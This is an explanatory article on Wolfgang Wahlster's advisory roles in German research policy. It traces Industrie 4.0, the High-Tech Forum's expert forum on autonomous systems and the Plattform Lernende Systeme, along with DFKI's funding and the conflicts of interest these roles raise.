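# Wolfgang Wahlster as an adviser on German research and AI policy

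## Wahlster, acatech and how Germany takes advice on research

Wolfgang Wahlster (born 1953) is a German computer scientist who headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit partnership of public bodies and companies, from 1997 until early 2019. He has also advised the federal government on research policy. He helped devise Industrie 4.0, the German programme for networking machines, products and software in manufacturing, and joined the steering committee of the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), an expert network on AI.

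Wahlster's field is conversation between people and computers. He studied computer science, physics and theoretical linguistics in Hamburg and took his doctorate there in 1981 with a thesis on dialogue systems that answer questions in ordinary language and can give reasons for their answers. His later work on spoken dialogue won him the German president's Zukunftspreis (Future Prize) in 2001, according to DFKI's *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019). The career dates come from GDNÄ's *Lebenslauf des 1. Vizepräsidenten* (2020), a CV that this society of German natural scientists and physicians published when he was its vice-president. He held the chair of artificial intelligence at Saarland University from 1982 to 2019. He became DFKI's founding scientific director in 1988 and later its chief executive. He has since given up managing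 the centre, and since 2019 he has been its "Chief Executive Advisor", which Software AG's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster* describes as chief strategic adviser to the executive board.

### acatech and its members

Two of the expert bodies on which Wahlster served have their offices at acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. The academy began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences and took its present form in 2007. The federal government and the states (Länder) have mandated it to supply policymakers with expert knowledge, as Fondation Universitaire's *acatech* notes.

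acatech's members are scientists, and they choose the new members. Under the current rules, published on its *Members* page, any member may nominate a candidate by sending the membership committee the reasons, a CV, a list of publications and possible referees. The committee, which consists of the academy's president and four other members, checks the nomination and collects references from within acatech. Its chair then takes a list to the executive board, and the general assembly votes on the candidates the board approves. No ministry takes part. In November 2025 the assembly elected 27 people and the membership passed 700, according to acatech (2025). Members work for the academy without pay.

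Governments provide acatech's core funding but do not pick its members. The federal government, the sixteen states and, separately, Bavaria contribute equally to this funding, which came to €3.75 million in 2021, according to acatech's *Transparency* page. The academy also receives project money from public and private sources.

According to DFKI's *Professor Wahlster accepted as foreign member of the Czech Academy of Engineering* (2021), acatech elected Wahlster a full member in 2004. It was then two years old and not yet a national academy. His CV from GDNÄ lists his offices in that society year by year, but for acatech it lists only full membership. When acatech (2023) congratulated him on an award for his life's work, it called him a member and named no post in the academy and no project he had led for it. It also mentioned his long service on the Research Council Industrie 4.0 and his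 seat on the platform's steering committee. Both bodies have offices at acatech, so he had a good deal to do with the academy's work without holding a post in it.

Some of acatech's advice travels in the ordinary way, through publications and events for members of parliament. The more direct route runs through the expert bodies whose offices it manages. The Research Council Industrie 4.0, for example, identifies research needs in manufacturing and proposes courses of action. acatech coordinates its work and the federal research ministry pays for it, as acatech's *Research Council appoints Klaus Bauer as new industry spokesperson* records. The ministry is thus both the customer for the advice and the addressee. (This ministry went by the initials BMBF until 2025 and has been called BMFTR since.)

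acatech has seen some need to keep its own roles apart. In September 2024 it began moving its transfer projects, which put research into practice, to a foundation with a separate legal identity. acatech gave as the aim a clearer organisational line between those projects and its scientific advice.

### The advisory bodies since 2006

The federal government adopted its High-Tech Strategy, a cross-ministry plan for research and innovation, in summer 2006. In the Bundesregierung's *Regierungserklärung zur Hightech-Strategie für Deutschland* (2006), a statement to parliament that September, the research minister Annette Schavan presented it as the first such strategy shared by all the ministries. A plan on that scale needed outside advice, and three advisory bodies matter for Wahlster's part in it.

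The Forschungsunion ("research union") was the earliest. In a written answer to parliament in November 2006, Deutscher Bundestag's *Politikberatung beim Bundesministerium für Bildung und Forschung* (2006), the government described it as one of five advisory bodies at the research ministry. Its task was to accompany the strategy as ministries carried it out and developed it further. Half of its 16 members came from companies and business associations, and half from science and public research institutes. State secretaries, the senior officials below a minister, attended from other ministries when the agenda touched their field. Members of the ministry's advisory bodies received no fee, only travel costs and up to €30 for each day of meetings. The government counted only two of the five bodies as permanent, and the Forschungsunion was not one of them. Of those two, only the council on student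 grants had its tasks fixed by statute. The recommendations that led to the Industrie 4.0 programme came from the Forschungsunion.

Its successor was the High-Tech Forum, which the research minister Johanna Wanka created in 2015 with 20 experts. Smaller expert forums on single subjects worked beneath it, as TU Dresden's *Frau Prof. Dr. Günther Mitglied des Hightech Forums* (2015) shows. Wanka drew the members from society at large as well as from business and science, whereas the Forschungsunion had been split evenly between business and science. A second High-Tech Forum met for the first time in January 2019, and High-Tech Forum's *Members* page names Wanka's successor, Anja Karliczek, as the minister who appointed it. It advised on a strategy that bundled more than €15 billion of federal research and innovation funding in 2018 alone, according to BMBF's *Hightech-Forum nimmt Arbeit auf*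 (2019), but had no vote on that money. One of its two chairs was a state secretary in the research ministry. The other was the president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation that itself depends on public funds, so Wahlster's position was not unusual in this respect.

The research ministry founded the Plattform Lernende Systeme in 2017, at acatech's suggestion. Its nearly 200 members from science, business and society draft positions on AI in working groups and set out options for action, according to the platform's *Fortschrittsbericht 2024 2025*. The ministry appoints the members of the steering committee, who decide the platform's strategy and subject matter, according to its *Steering committee* page. The committee has no control over the federal budget, but it has access to the research minister, who chairs it together with the president of acatech, as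 the platform reported when Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert took over as chairs. At the committee's seventeenth meeting, in June 2026, members discussed the government's new AI roadmap with Bär in person (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

All three bodies only advise. An adviser can still matter a great deal, because a ministry that has appointed a council and sends its own people to the meetings has some reason to listen. Only the individual programmes can show how far this happened in Wahlster's case.

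### How DFKI earns its money

acatech can count on core funding every year. DFKI cannot. In its entry in the federal lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the centre states that it has no institutional base funding and that its existence and growth depend on winning projects. The entry itemises the public grants above €10,000 that DFKI received in 2025. There are 22 of them, in narrow bands, and they add up to about €71 million.

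| Source of grants to DFKI, 2025 | Million euros (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 25.5 |
| Federal economics ministry | 9.1 |
| Seven other federal ministries | 8.5 |
| Six states (Lower Saxony, Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate, Bremen, Hesse, Schleswig-Holstein) | 17.8 |
| European Commission | 8.6 |
| Other public bodies and foundations | 1.5 |

The research ministry is by far the largest single source of funding, providing more than a third of the total. It awards a separate grant for each application, under the standard conditions for federal research projects. The states also fund DFKI by project, each paying for the site on its own territory.

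Development contracts from industry are the other main source of income. It is harder to say how much they bring in, because the published accounts do not separate public from private money. DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* puts the value of the centre's total output for the year at €93.8 million, slightly less than in 2024. The grants equal about three quarters of that figure. This is a rough guide at best, since a grant that arrives in one year may pay for work in another, and DFKI has to pass some of its European money on to project partners. The centre ended 2025 with a surplus of €47,576, after a loss of about €331,000 the year before. Its staff cost €72.1 million, and with so small a surplus it has to keep winning projects to pay them.

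The figures describe DFKI six years after Wahlster left its management. In 2018, his last full year in charge, it was much smaller, with an annual budget of about €48.8 million, 620 professional staff and 460 graduate students, according to DFKI (2019). Its shareholders then included three universities, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, BMW, Google, Intel, Microsoft, SAP and Volkswagen.

The supervisory board has much the same mixture today. Of the 38 members DFKI lists, one comes from the federal research ministry, five from state governments, four from universities, one from Fraunhofer and 27 from companies, including Airbus, Bosch, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia. An executive of Sartorius Ventures chairs the board, and an official from the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate is the deputy chair. Company representatives are a majority, although most of the funding is probably public.

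### Adviser and applicant

The research ministry is DFKI's biggest funder, has a seat on its supervisory board and, as the federal body that oversees the centre, receives regular reports from it. The ministry also appointed expert bodies on which Wahlster served. Whatever one thinks of Wahlster, this arrangement raises the question of whether a ministry can get disinterested advice on how much to spend on AI research, and on what kind, from the head of an institute that will apply for the money.

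As of June 2026, DFKI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register names Wahlster as one of seven people who directly represent its interests. Its declared lobbying is small, with costs of between €10,001 and €20,000 for 2025 and the equivalent of a tenth of one full-time post. DFKI stated that it was not currently seeking to change any particular law, and described itself as in reliable contact with federal ministries at all levels. The entry implies no wrongdoing, but it does show that Wahlster formally represents DFKI's interests while also having a reputation as an independent expert on the field in which DFKI works.

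Parliament had argued over arrangements of this sort before Industrie 4.0 existed. In autumn 2006, members of the left-wing party Die Linke asked the government several questions about outside advice at the research ministry. Their last and sharpest question was whether advisers were increasingly developing and writing policy themselves, moving the work out of the federal administration and giving more influence to interest groups without a democratic mandate. In a short reply to the Bundestag, the government said it did not share this view. It said that advice gave government action a basis in outside expertise, and that decisions remained entirely with the constitutional bodies responsible for them. The exchange was about advisory bodies in general and did not mention Wahlster or DFKI.

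The government is right about the formal position, since the three bodies have limited powers. But its answer does not quite meet the objection, which was about who drafts the options ministers choose from. The usual defence of expert councils is practical. The people who know most about a technology are mostly those who work on it, and they nearly always have a stake in its funding. A ministry that barred everyone who might later apply for a grant would have had few people left to ask about AI in Germany, and would have had to leave out the head of the country's best-known AI centre. The make-up of the Forschungsunion openly followed the same reasoning, since half its seats went to business.

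I find this defence persuasive as a reason for inviting such people, but weaker as a reason for accepting their recommendations uncritically, especially when they recommend spending more on their own field. Unpaid service addresses the concern about personal gain, but not the institute's interest. The application procedure is a better safeguard, because even if a ministry follows advice to fund AI, DFKI must still submit a proposal like anyone else. But a larger budget for AI research benefits a large AI research centre even if every application is judged fairly. Nothing in the register entry, the accounts or the parliamentary answer connects any grant to advice that Wahlster gave.

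In August 2006 the cabinet also decided to create an Expert Commission on Research and Innovation, which was to consist of up to six academics who specialise in studying innovation and to report every two years from 2008, following a resolution of parliament. Such scholars have less to gain from a particular programme, but they also know less about the technology. The government wanted advice both from them and from people with a stake in the result, such as Wahlster.

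## The Forschungsunion and the Industrie 4.0 programme

The Forschungsunion advised the federal government from 2006 and was still publishing recommendations in April 2013. Its office was in Berlin at the Stifterverband, a donors' association for science. The council's "promoter groups" (Promotorengruppen) each worked on a single field. The communication group consisted of Wahlster for DFKI, Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post DHL, and its speaker, Henning Kagermann, a physicist from the software company SAP who became president of acatech.

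The government had focused the High-Tech Strategy on five fields, including communication. It chose ten "future projects" (Zukunftsprojekte) within these fields on the Forschungsunion's advice and described them in BMBF's *Zukunftsprojekte der Hightech-Strategie (HTS-Aktionsplan)* (2012), an action plan for all the ministries.

| Field | Future projects |
|---|---|
| Climate and energy | Carbon-neutral cities; renewable raw materials in place of oil; a new energy supply |
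| Health and nutrition | Individualised medicine; prevention and nutrition; independent living in old age |
| Mobility | Sustainable mobility |
| Communication | Internet-based services for business; Industrie 4.0 |
| Security | Secure identities |

A future project was a common goal around which ministries coordinated their research programmes. Each ministry paid from its own budget, with no separate fund for the project. The government planned to spend almost €27 billion on the five fields and related key technologies between 2010 and 2013. It set aside up to €200 million for Industrie 4.0 and up to €300 million for internet-based services, the other project in the communication field.

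In *Wohlstand durch Forschung*, its 2013 review of the strategy, the federal government said it had set goals and priorities since 2006 in line with the Forschungsunion's recommendations. This is the government's account of its own advisers, and it leaves out any advice that ministers rejected. For Industrie 4.0, though, it is fairly easy to trace how the advisers' recommendation reached the budget.

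### From an idea to a budget line

The name "Industrie 4.0" first reached a wide public in April 2011 at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. The sociologist Pfeiffer (2017), in *The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making*, credits the term to Kagermann, Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas, who launched it at a press conference there. The three also wrote an article on the idea that year. Lukas, a physicist, was a senior official at the federal research ministry.

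The communication group set up a working group on Industrie 4.0 at the end of 2011. Kagermann and Siegfried Dais of Bosch chaired the working group, which began work in January 2012. On 2 October 2012 it published an advance version of its final report, *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig 2012). The final version followed in April 2013 under the same title.

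By then the government had already decided to spend the €200 million. The action plan lists an event on 19 April 2012 as still to come, so officials must have finished the text before that date, about half a year before the advance version of the report appeared. The report could therefore influence how ministries spent the money, but the decision to spend it rested on earlier advice. In the plan, BMBF attributed the proposals for the project mainly to the Forschungsunion and promised to base concrete measures on them and on the ministries' own expertise. It also announced a temporary working group led by industry, a forum in October 2012 and a second phase in 2013 that would build on the forum's results.

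Lukas's part makes it harder to say who was advising whom. He helped to launch the idea in 2011, his ministry adopted it within about a year, and he then attended the working group as a guest. The April 2013 guest list has three people from the research ministry and two from the economics ministry. Die Linke had asked in 2006 whether advisers were writing government policy. In this case an official had also helped to write the advice. One advantage was that the advisers learned early what a ministry could fund. But two members of the Forschungsunion had developed Industrie 4.0 with a ministry official, so the Forschungsunion's support for it was not an independent check on the ministry's judgement.

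### What the working group proposed

The technical basis of the programme is the cyber-physical system. Machines, cars and medical devices have long contained small computers, known as embedded systems. When these connect to each other and to the internet, software can read the state of physical objects and act on them. In *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0*, Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013) define Industrie 4.0 as the integration of such systems into production and logistics and the use of the "internet of things and services" in industrial processes. Their definition includes the consequences for business models and the organisation of work. They also mention a technical precondition, the internet protocol IPv6, which was introduced in 2012 and supplied enough addresses to put ordinary objects online.

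The second element is a product that carries its own data. In the report's "smart factory", staff and machines can identify and locate every product at any time, and call up its history, its current state and the alternative routes to finishing it. Under the name SemProM, or "digital product memory", the research ministry had already funded radio sensors that sit inside a product and give users information on its origin and authenticity throughout its life.

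Large carmakers already give each car body its own barcode at the start of the line, a step workers call the "christening", and later stations fit the options the customer ordered. Pfeiffer uses this example to argue that much of Industrie 4.0 was not new. Under Industrie 4.0, the body would have a transponder that sends its position and production status to the machines. If a welding station broke down, the machines could use this data to find a free station able to do the job and send the body there without waiting for a planner to change the schedule. The supplier could also see from the data that a part is needed later than expected.

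Industrie 4.0 depends on three kinds of connection. The factory's machines have to exchange data with the company's business software, which the working group called vertical integration. Companies have to exchange data with their suppliers and customers from order to delivery, which it called horizontal integration. Engineers need a continuous digital record from a product's design through its manufacture. The group expected factories with all three connections to make even single items at a profit.

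Germany was to follow a "dual strategy". Its machine builders would become the leading suppliers of the technology, and Germany would also develop leading markets for it. The April 2013 report names eight fields for action:

- **Standards:** Companies can connect their production only if they share a single set of standards. The group wanted a reference architecture, a general technical description into which the individual standards fit.
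- **Safety and security:** Machines must not endanger people, and outsiders must not get at machines or data. The proposals include security architectures built in from the start and unique proofs of identity.
- **Work:** Companies should plan technology and work organisation together and let employees take part. The group also asked for model projects.
- **Training:** Employees need to go on learning throughout their careers, as close to the workplace as possible.
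- **Other fields:** The remaining four are broadband networks, methods for handling complex systems, the law and the efficient use of resources.

The research agenda covered cyber-physical systems, the three kinds of connection and the future of work. Parts of it were more cautious than talk of a fourth industrial revolution suggests. The group described the way to Industrie 4.0 as an evolutionary process, and it wanted someone to calculate whether smart factories would save more resources than they used.

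The text changed noticeably over the winter. In October the legal questions shared a page with the preliminary recommendations. By April, after a workshop with outside experts, they had their own chapter of about four pages, which covered topics such as liability, company data and personal data. Resource efficiency had also become a separate field. The seven preliminary recommendations in the October version included competence centres and demonstration factories. Research institutes such as DFKI, which depends on project funding, could hope to run some of these centres and factories.

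### What can be traced to Wahlster

Wahlster was one of the three people behind the name "Industrie 4.0" and belonged to the three-member group that set up the working group. acatech's *Industrie 4.0* confirms that he also led one of the working group's five subgroups, the one on people and work. His research on how people and machines communicate made him a more natural choice for this than his post as a professor of artificial intelligence may suggest. A manager from Bosch Software Innovations led the subgroup on technology.

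The programme's best-known picture, a chart of four industrial revolutions, came from his institute. The report gives its source as "DFKI 2011". The first revolution begins with the mechanical loom of 1784 and the second with the conveyor lines of the Cincinnati slaughterhouses in 1870. The third starts in 1969 with the Modicon 084, the first programmable controller for machines, and the fourth is the present, with cyber-physical systems. The government's action plan opens its chapter on Industrie 4.0 with the same sequence in very similar words. This is probably the clearest case of an idea moving from DFKI into a government document, although Lukas could have brought it into the ministry just as easily as Wahlster.

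His share in the rest of the text is harder to establish. The German edition names Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig as publishers, while the English edition, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2013), names them as authors. The German edition credits a core writing team of 13, mostly from companies, industry associations and acatech, which includes none of the three. Two DFKI employees, Dietmar Dengler and Alassane Ndiaye, had belonged to the core team of the October version but were among the further contributors in April. The chapters on work and training cover the subject of Wahlster's subgroup, so it is reasonable to connect him with their general line, although no single recommendation is attributed to him alone.

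### Who was missing, and who set the agenda

The Forschungsunion's even split between business and science left no seats for consumer groups, environmental organisations or other parts of civil society. This matters because the programme was meant to change working life and promised help with energy use and an ageing population. The working group was a little broader. Ingrid Sehrbrock of the trade union confederation DGB was a member, and Constanze Kurz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall was in the core writing team, but the lists of members and authors contain no consumer or environmental organisation. The council's successor, the High-Tech Forum, included such members, so the ministry seems to have seen room for improvement.

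Computer scientists also had a head start over other disciplines. Kagermann and colleagues admitted in October 2012 that the project had begun from the viewpoint of information technology and that production researchers and user industries had joined later. They added that other disciplines would naturally stress other things, and offered the report as a contribution to a discussion.

Pfeiffer, who analysed more than 220 publications from 2009 to 2015, went further in her criticism and concluded that the success of Industrie 4.0 was "first and foremost the result of professionally managed agenda setting". She thought its inventors were vague about technical details and promised partly conflicting goals. She was also sceptical about the economic forecasts associated with the term. One study predicted €78 billion of additional growth in Germany by 2025 from six sectors, then used a multiplier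 to reach €267.5 billion for the whole economy. A later comparison of such studies found that the necessary investment would probably cancel out the growth.

She argues, however, that the three Germans were not the driving force behind the international interest in their project. Consultancies such as Deloitte had been warning since 2009 that the old industrial countries were losing ground, and in January 2011 the World Economic Forum started three initiatives on manufacturing, three months before the press conference in Hannover. Siegfried Russwurm of Siemens took part in them and later led a subgroup of the German working group.

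The order of events only partly supports Pfeiffer's explanation. According to the action plan, experts presented a national roadmap for embedded systems at the end of 2009, on the research ministry's initiative, and business, science and the ministry published a research agenda on the same subject that December. The technical side of Industrie 4.0 was therefore under way in Germany before the forum's initiatives began. Her explanation better fits the story told about the technology, in which a revolution would rescue endangered industries, because that story resembled what the consultants were writing.

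Pfeiffer herself praised the German debate at a parliamentary hearing in December 2015. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 50. Sitzung* (2015), she told members that people in other EU countries had hardly discussed the subject, while in Germany it had reached society at large. She credited this partly to acatech and partly to institutions such as the social partnership between unions and employers. Ariane Hellinger, who had edited the report at acatech, spoke for IG Metall. She was pleased that work now received far more attention than at the beginning, but thought that research still concentrated too much on technology.

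### What came of it

The hearing, held four and a half years after Hannover, also gives an early view of the results. Kagermann welcomed a motion by the governing parties that took up his working group's main recommendations, and asked members to check whether the ministries had moved money to the subject in proportion to its importance. Norbert Lütke-Entrup of Siemens reported that industry had agreed on a reference architecture model, so at least one central recommendation had produced a concrete result. He added that nobody in Germany could still claim not to have heard of Industrie 4.0.

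Gerrit Sames, a professor at a university of applied sciences in Hesse, had asked medium-sized companies about their progress with Industrie 4.0. He reported that 74 per cent knew of it but did not know where to begin. This was a serious gap, because 72 per cent of Germany's industrial employees worked in companies with fewer than 1,000 staff. Published examples mostly came from large companies, and applying for a grant was so complicated that small firms gave up at once. Pfeiffer complained that research on work was slow, since a project could take a year and a half to start and then ran for three years.

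The action plan set the goal of making Germany the leading supplier of cyber-physical systems by 2020. The research minister Johanna Wanka already described Germany as the leading supplier of intelligent, networked production in her foreword to the government's 2013 review. The federal government cited an 8.5 per cent rise in information technology employment since 2008 as evidence of progress in communication, though this is weak evidence of progress in factories.

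The most recent assessment comes from the Research Council Industrie 4.0 (Forschungsbeirat), which advises the ministries and the Plattform Industrie 4.0, the network that took over the subject in 2013. Its *Strategiepapier des Forschungsbeirats Industrie 4.0*, published in April 2026, reports successes in individual companies. Some have shortened their production times or reduced stoppages by monitoring machines in real time and servicing them before they fail. But Industrie 4.0 is still not in general use in Germany, and the country has not turned its lead in research into a lead in practice. The cost of investment and the changes to their processes deter small and medium-sized companies.

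The council concedes that Industrie 4.0 has only partly delivered the lower costs and higher efficiency it promised. Productivity has risen less than expected and in places has stagnated, and some companies now doubt the whole idea. The council hopes that artificial intelligence will still deliver the gains. It also warns that China and the United States are catching up in mechanical engineering and manufacturing or have already overtaken former German market leaders. This warning is relevant to Wahlster's later claim that Germany leads in industrial AI.

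The paper lists 14 experts as contributors, including Wahlster, Kagermann and three more who had been members of the working group in 2013. The council is therefore partly judging its own members' earlier work, and its admissions are more believable because those members had every reason to present the programme as a success. Its call for further research deserves more caution. The council argues that Industrie 4.0 involves more than putting known technology into practice, but cost and complexity were already holding smaller companies back in 2015.

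## The forum on autonomous systems and the Plattform Lernende Systeme

The High-Tech Forum (Hightech-Forum), which succeeded the Forschungsunion in 2015, left the detailed work to eight expert forums. Kagermann was the speaker of the forum on autonomous systems, and Wahlster led the fifth of its six working groups, according to Hightech-Forum's interim report, *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016). His group dealt with "technological enablers", the methods that any autonomous system needs. Managers from Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and the electrical company Hager led the groups on factories, road and rail traffic, and the smart home. Jürgen Beyerer of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft led the group on hostile environments, such as the deep sea or a nuclear plant under demolition. Holger Brackemann of Stiftung Warentest, which tests products for consumers, led the group on law and society.

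The working group on Industrie 4.0 had included no consumer organisation, so Brackemann's post was an improvement. Otherwise, mostly the same people and organisations were involved. acatech coordinated the work, and the experts whom the forum thanked for their support included Lukas, the ministry official who had helped to launch Industrie 4.0.

The forum handed its interim report to Wanka at the Hannover Messe in April 2016. A short version of the final report went to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the CeBIT computer fair in 2017, and the long version, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, followed in April. It gives the expert forum's opinion, not necessarily that of all 20 members of the High-Tech Forum.

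### What counts as autonomous

The forum called a system autonomous only if it reaches a goal set by a person and adapts to the situation, without human steering or detailed programming. Many machines that people call autonomous would not meet this definition. A remote-controlled machine follows its operator's commands. An assistance system helps a person, who can switch it on and overrule it. An automated system carries out a fixed sequence of actions that it cannot change.

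Machine learning is essential to this, because nobody could specify a sensible reaction to every situation in advance. The forum also distinguished systems by how long they can manage alone. An aircraft's autopilot works alone for a short time and in standard situations, whereas a space robot may have to pursue its goal for months. Several autonomous systems can combine into a larger one, such as the heating, locks and lighting in a house. Each part must then keep doing its main job if the larger system breaks down.

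### The reference architecture

Wahlster's group drew up a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts an autonomous system needs and how they fit together. The group started from *Autonome Systeme*, a DFKI paper published in July 2015 by Wahlster and Frank Kirchner, who headed DFKI's robotics centre. *Autonome Systeme* described a loop in which sensors observe the surroundings, artificial intelligence interprets the observations and plans actions, and actuators (motors, brakes, grippers) carry them out. The loop repeats until the system reaches its goal.

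The forum's version divides the middle component into four modules, for perception and interpretation, learning and reasoning, planning, and communication. The modules draw on an episodic memory of what has happened to the system, a discourse memory of its conversations, and a library of plans that have worked before. They also draw on models of the field of use, typical tasks, cooperation with others and the individual user.

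In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Grundlage autonomer Systeme*, a paper he wrote under his own name after the final report, Wahlster used a car to illustrate what the modules have to do. In fog, the camera may classify the vehicle ahead as a motorcycle while the radar indicates a car with a broken tail light, so the software has to weigh one reading against the other. It is unclear whether a sign limiting speed to 80 kilometres an hour "in the wet" applies in a light summer shower. At roadworks, the camera can detect a green light, but the software cannot determine when it will turn red. Wahlster therefore wanted methods that calculate with probabilities and vague or missing information.

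The car then needs a plan. Planning software contains a formal model of the world, the current situation, the available actions and the goal. It simulates sequences of actions and looks for one that reaches the goal within the limits on time, energy and safety. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so the software estimates how far each simulated state is from the goal and examines the most promising ones first. The car often has little time to plan. If it has to leave the motorway in four kilometres, for example, it has only a few seconds to decide whether to overtake a lorry.

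Plan recognition works in the opposite direction, inferring a probable goal from observed actions. If another car is accelerating on the slip road with its left indicator on, its driver presumably wants to join the motorway. The same method helps predict whether a pedestrian is about to step onto a zebra crossing or waiting for someone.

Wahlster was impressed that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained a neural network to turn camera images of a country road directly into steering commands, and he found this approach attractive for fast reactions. But he argued that learning alone cannot guarantee safe behaviour. In his design, an early version of the hybrid AI he later promoted, the network proposes actions and a planner simulates their consequences, which lets people check and understand the choice. His argument has a weakness, because a planner can only check an action against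 its model of the world, and in a car much of that model comes from learned perception. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, the planner may well approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Handing control to a person

Wahlster's own speciality, conversation between people and machines, is most visible in the rules for handing over control. In his example, a car's route leads into an area for which it has no sufficiently detailed map. The passengers hear a message that someone must take over in three minutes and why, while a screen marks the area on the map. They can ask questions if there is time. The system should also take into account how attentive the person taking over is and how busy they already are. The driver can give control back after the difficult stretch, so the architecture provides for transfer in both directions.

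Below this, a technical fallback takes over if the central controls fail completely. A backup mechanism or a radio remote control brings the vehicle into a safe state and sends an alarm. Wahlster also wanted a complete record of inputs, outputs and internal steps, so that investigators could determine liability after an accident.

Three minutes is a convenient example because software can detect a gap in a map long before the car gets there. If a sensor fails at motorway speed, there is no time for a conversation, and the fallback has to work without human help. The forum warned that a simple emergency stop was not enough and that a sudden handover must not happen.

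DFKI was testing cooperation between people and robots in factories. In the Hybr-iT project, which the research ministry funded, five workers wearing augmented-reality headsets shared assembly tasks with three robots. A demonstration at CeBIT in 2017 linked eight robots and five people at three sites. The team still needed a human leader to resolve conflicts and bottlenecks. Wahlster conceded that autonomous systems lacked common sense and were, in most situations, inferior to people in movement and in social and emotional intelligence.

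Wahlster's contribution is easier to trace here than in the Industrie 4.0 report. He states that the architecture was developed under his leadership, the forum credits its diagrams of it to DFKI, and three DFKI employees did the coordination and editing for his working group. Chapter 7 of the final report, on enabling technologies, repeats five definitions from the 2015 paper almost word for word. They cover fault tolerance, learning without outside help, cooperation, acting with foresight, and self-explanation, which is the ability of a system to give a person understandable reasons for its decisions. The forum says that science and industry worked closely together on the architecture, so it was not his alone, but its basic ideas had come from DFKI.

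### Ground rules

The forum thought that most ethical questions would only become clear with experience. For the beginning, it considered a few ground rules sufficient, and it drew them from the ethicist Peter Dabrock:

- Protecting people comes before protecting animals and property.
- If harm to people is unavoidable, the system should keep the risk of injury as low as possible and must not discriminate against any group.
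- People can take back control at any time.
- The system documents possible malfunctions in a way that others can follow.

The third rule is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same report. In the chapter on society, the Hightech-Forum states that a system is only truly autonomous if there is no real return of control to a person. People who use fully autonomous systems to live more independently therefore give up some of their own decisions. The right to take over is of little use to an elderly person who relies on a machine because they cannot act themselves. The forum also mentions emergencies in medicine and care in which an unrestricted return of control could defeat the purpose of the system.

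Manufacturers could also misuse the rule. If the system may pass control to a person whenever it meets something unfamiliar, the company can blame that person for an accident. The forum recognized this danger and insisted that manufacturers remain responsible. It accepted handovers started by the system only if the person knows they can happen and has enough time to prepare. This condition makes the rule workable for cars but does little to help the patient, and the forum left such conflicts to public debate and later regulation.

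### The eight recommendations

The forum mainly asked for a new "future project" on autonomous systems, in the tradition of Industrie 4.0, and for more AI funding, especially for machine learning. Eight recommendations were to form the project's content.

The forum recommended a research programme on supporting technologies, including fast 5G networks, detailed maps and ways of tracing a system's decisions. The programme would also study effects on users, jobs and the environment. The forum wanted public authorities and companies to release anonymised data for training. It also called for innovation laboratories where research institutes and companies would work together, and for a standard procedure for transferring control, most urgently in vehicles.

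The forum proposed that testing take place partly in a shared simulation environment, where certifiers could examine different systems, including how they behave towards people and whether they comply with legal and ethical requirements. A roadmap for international standards would help parts from different suppliers work together.

The forum was cautious about new laws and thought that existing rules on product safety and liability were often sufficient. It wanted the government to clarify who is liable among manufacturers, operators and users, and to check whether warranty law should cover software updates. "Experimental clauses" would allow trials for a limited time with the consent of those directly involved. The government was to draft national rules in close consultation with the industries concerned and make them compatible with international ones. The forum also wanted data protection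 re-examined, because people's right to control their personal data can conflict with the demand for training data.

The forum recommended that the public dialogue start early, while ministries were still designing their funding programmes, and cover risks as well as benefits. In places the forum treated public doubts mainly as an obstacle to acceptance. The chapter on society is more careful and distinguishes whether people *will* accept a technology from whether they *should*. It warns that surveys only capture present attitudes, which may change. The remaining recommendation was to investigate the effects on work and plan the training employees would need.

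Several of these proposals suited DFKI, which was already running Hybr-iT with ministry money. The forum named DFKI first in its list of strong German research institutions, a few pages before recommending that the state strengthen existing ones.

The economic case was also weaker than the tone of the reports suggests. The interim report cited a potential of about €270 billion for Germany from Industrie 4.0, almost certainly the multiplied figure that Pfeiffer criticised. A year later the forum admitted that no targeted, comparative studies of the market for autonomous systems existed yet, and it recommended commissioning one.

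### The founding of the platform

In May 2017, a month after the final report, Wanka announced a future project on "learning systems" rather than autonomous systems. In his own paper, Wahlster had called for a third future project, after Industrie 4.0 and one on internet-based services. Officials had probably been preparing Wanka's project while the forum was still at work, since a month is very little time for a ministry to design one.

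The project became the Plattform Lernende Systeme. Its launch announcement, *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, describes the platform as a follow-up to the expert forum. Later accounts differ on who proposed it. The platform's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020) names the expert forum and acatech, while its *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum* (2022) names the High-Tech Forum and acatech. The latest progress report mentions only acatech. The earlier versions fit the sequence of events better.

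Wahlster was one of the first five members of the steering committee. The other four were Wanka, Dieter Spath, who was president of acatech, the president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and a founder of the software company RapidMiner. Five more members, four of them from companies, joined before the working groups started in October 2017. At the launch, Wanka praised DFKI as the world's most powerful AI research institute by revenue. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the committee had 13 members in January 2026, still including Wahlster. It now includes Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist from Tübingen, but nobody from a trade union or consumer organisation.

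The working groups are more varied. The one on employment has members from three unions and the employers' federation, and Dabrock belongs to the one on law and ethics. The platform also keeps some of the forum's structure. The first group has "technological enablers" in its name, like Wahlster's old group, and Beyerer now leads the robotics group with Elsa Kirchner of DFKI. The members are volunteers, supported by an office of 14 staff in Munich and Berlin.

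The platform calls itself an independent broker. This fits its working groups, in which people with opposing interests write papers together. It fits the steering committee less well, because the research ministry appoints the members and the minister is one of the two chairs.

### The position paper of November 2020

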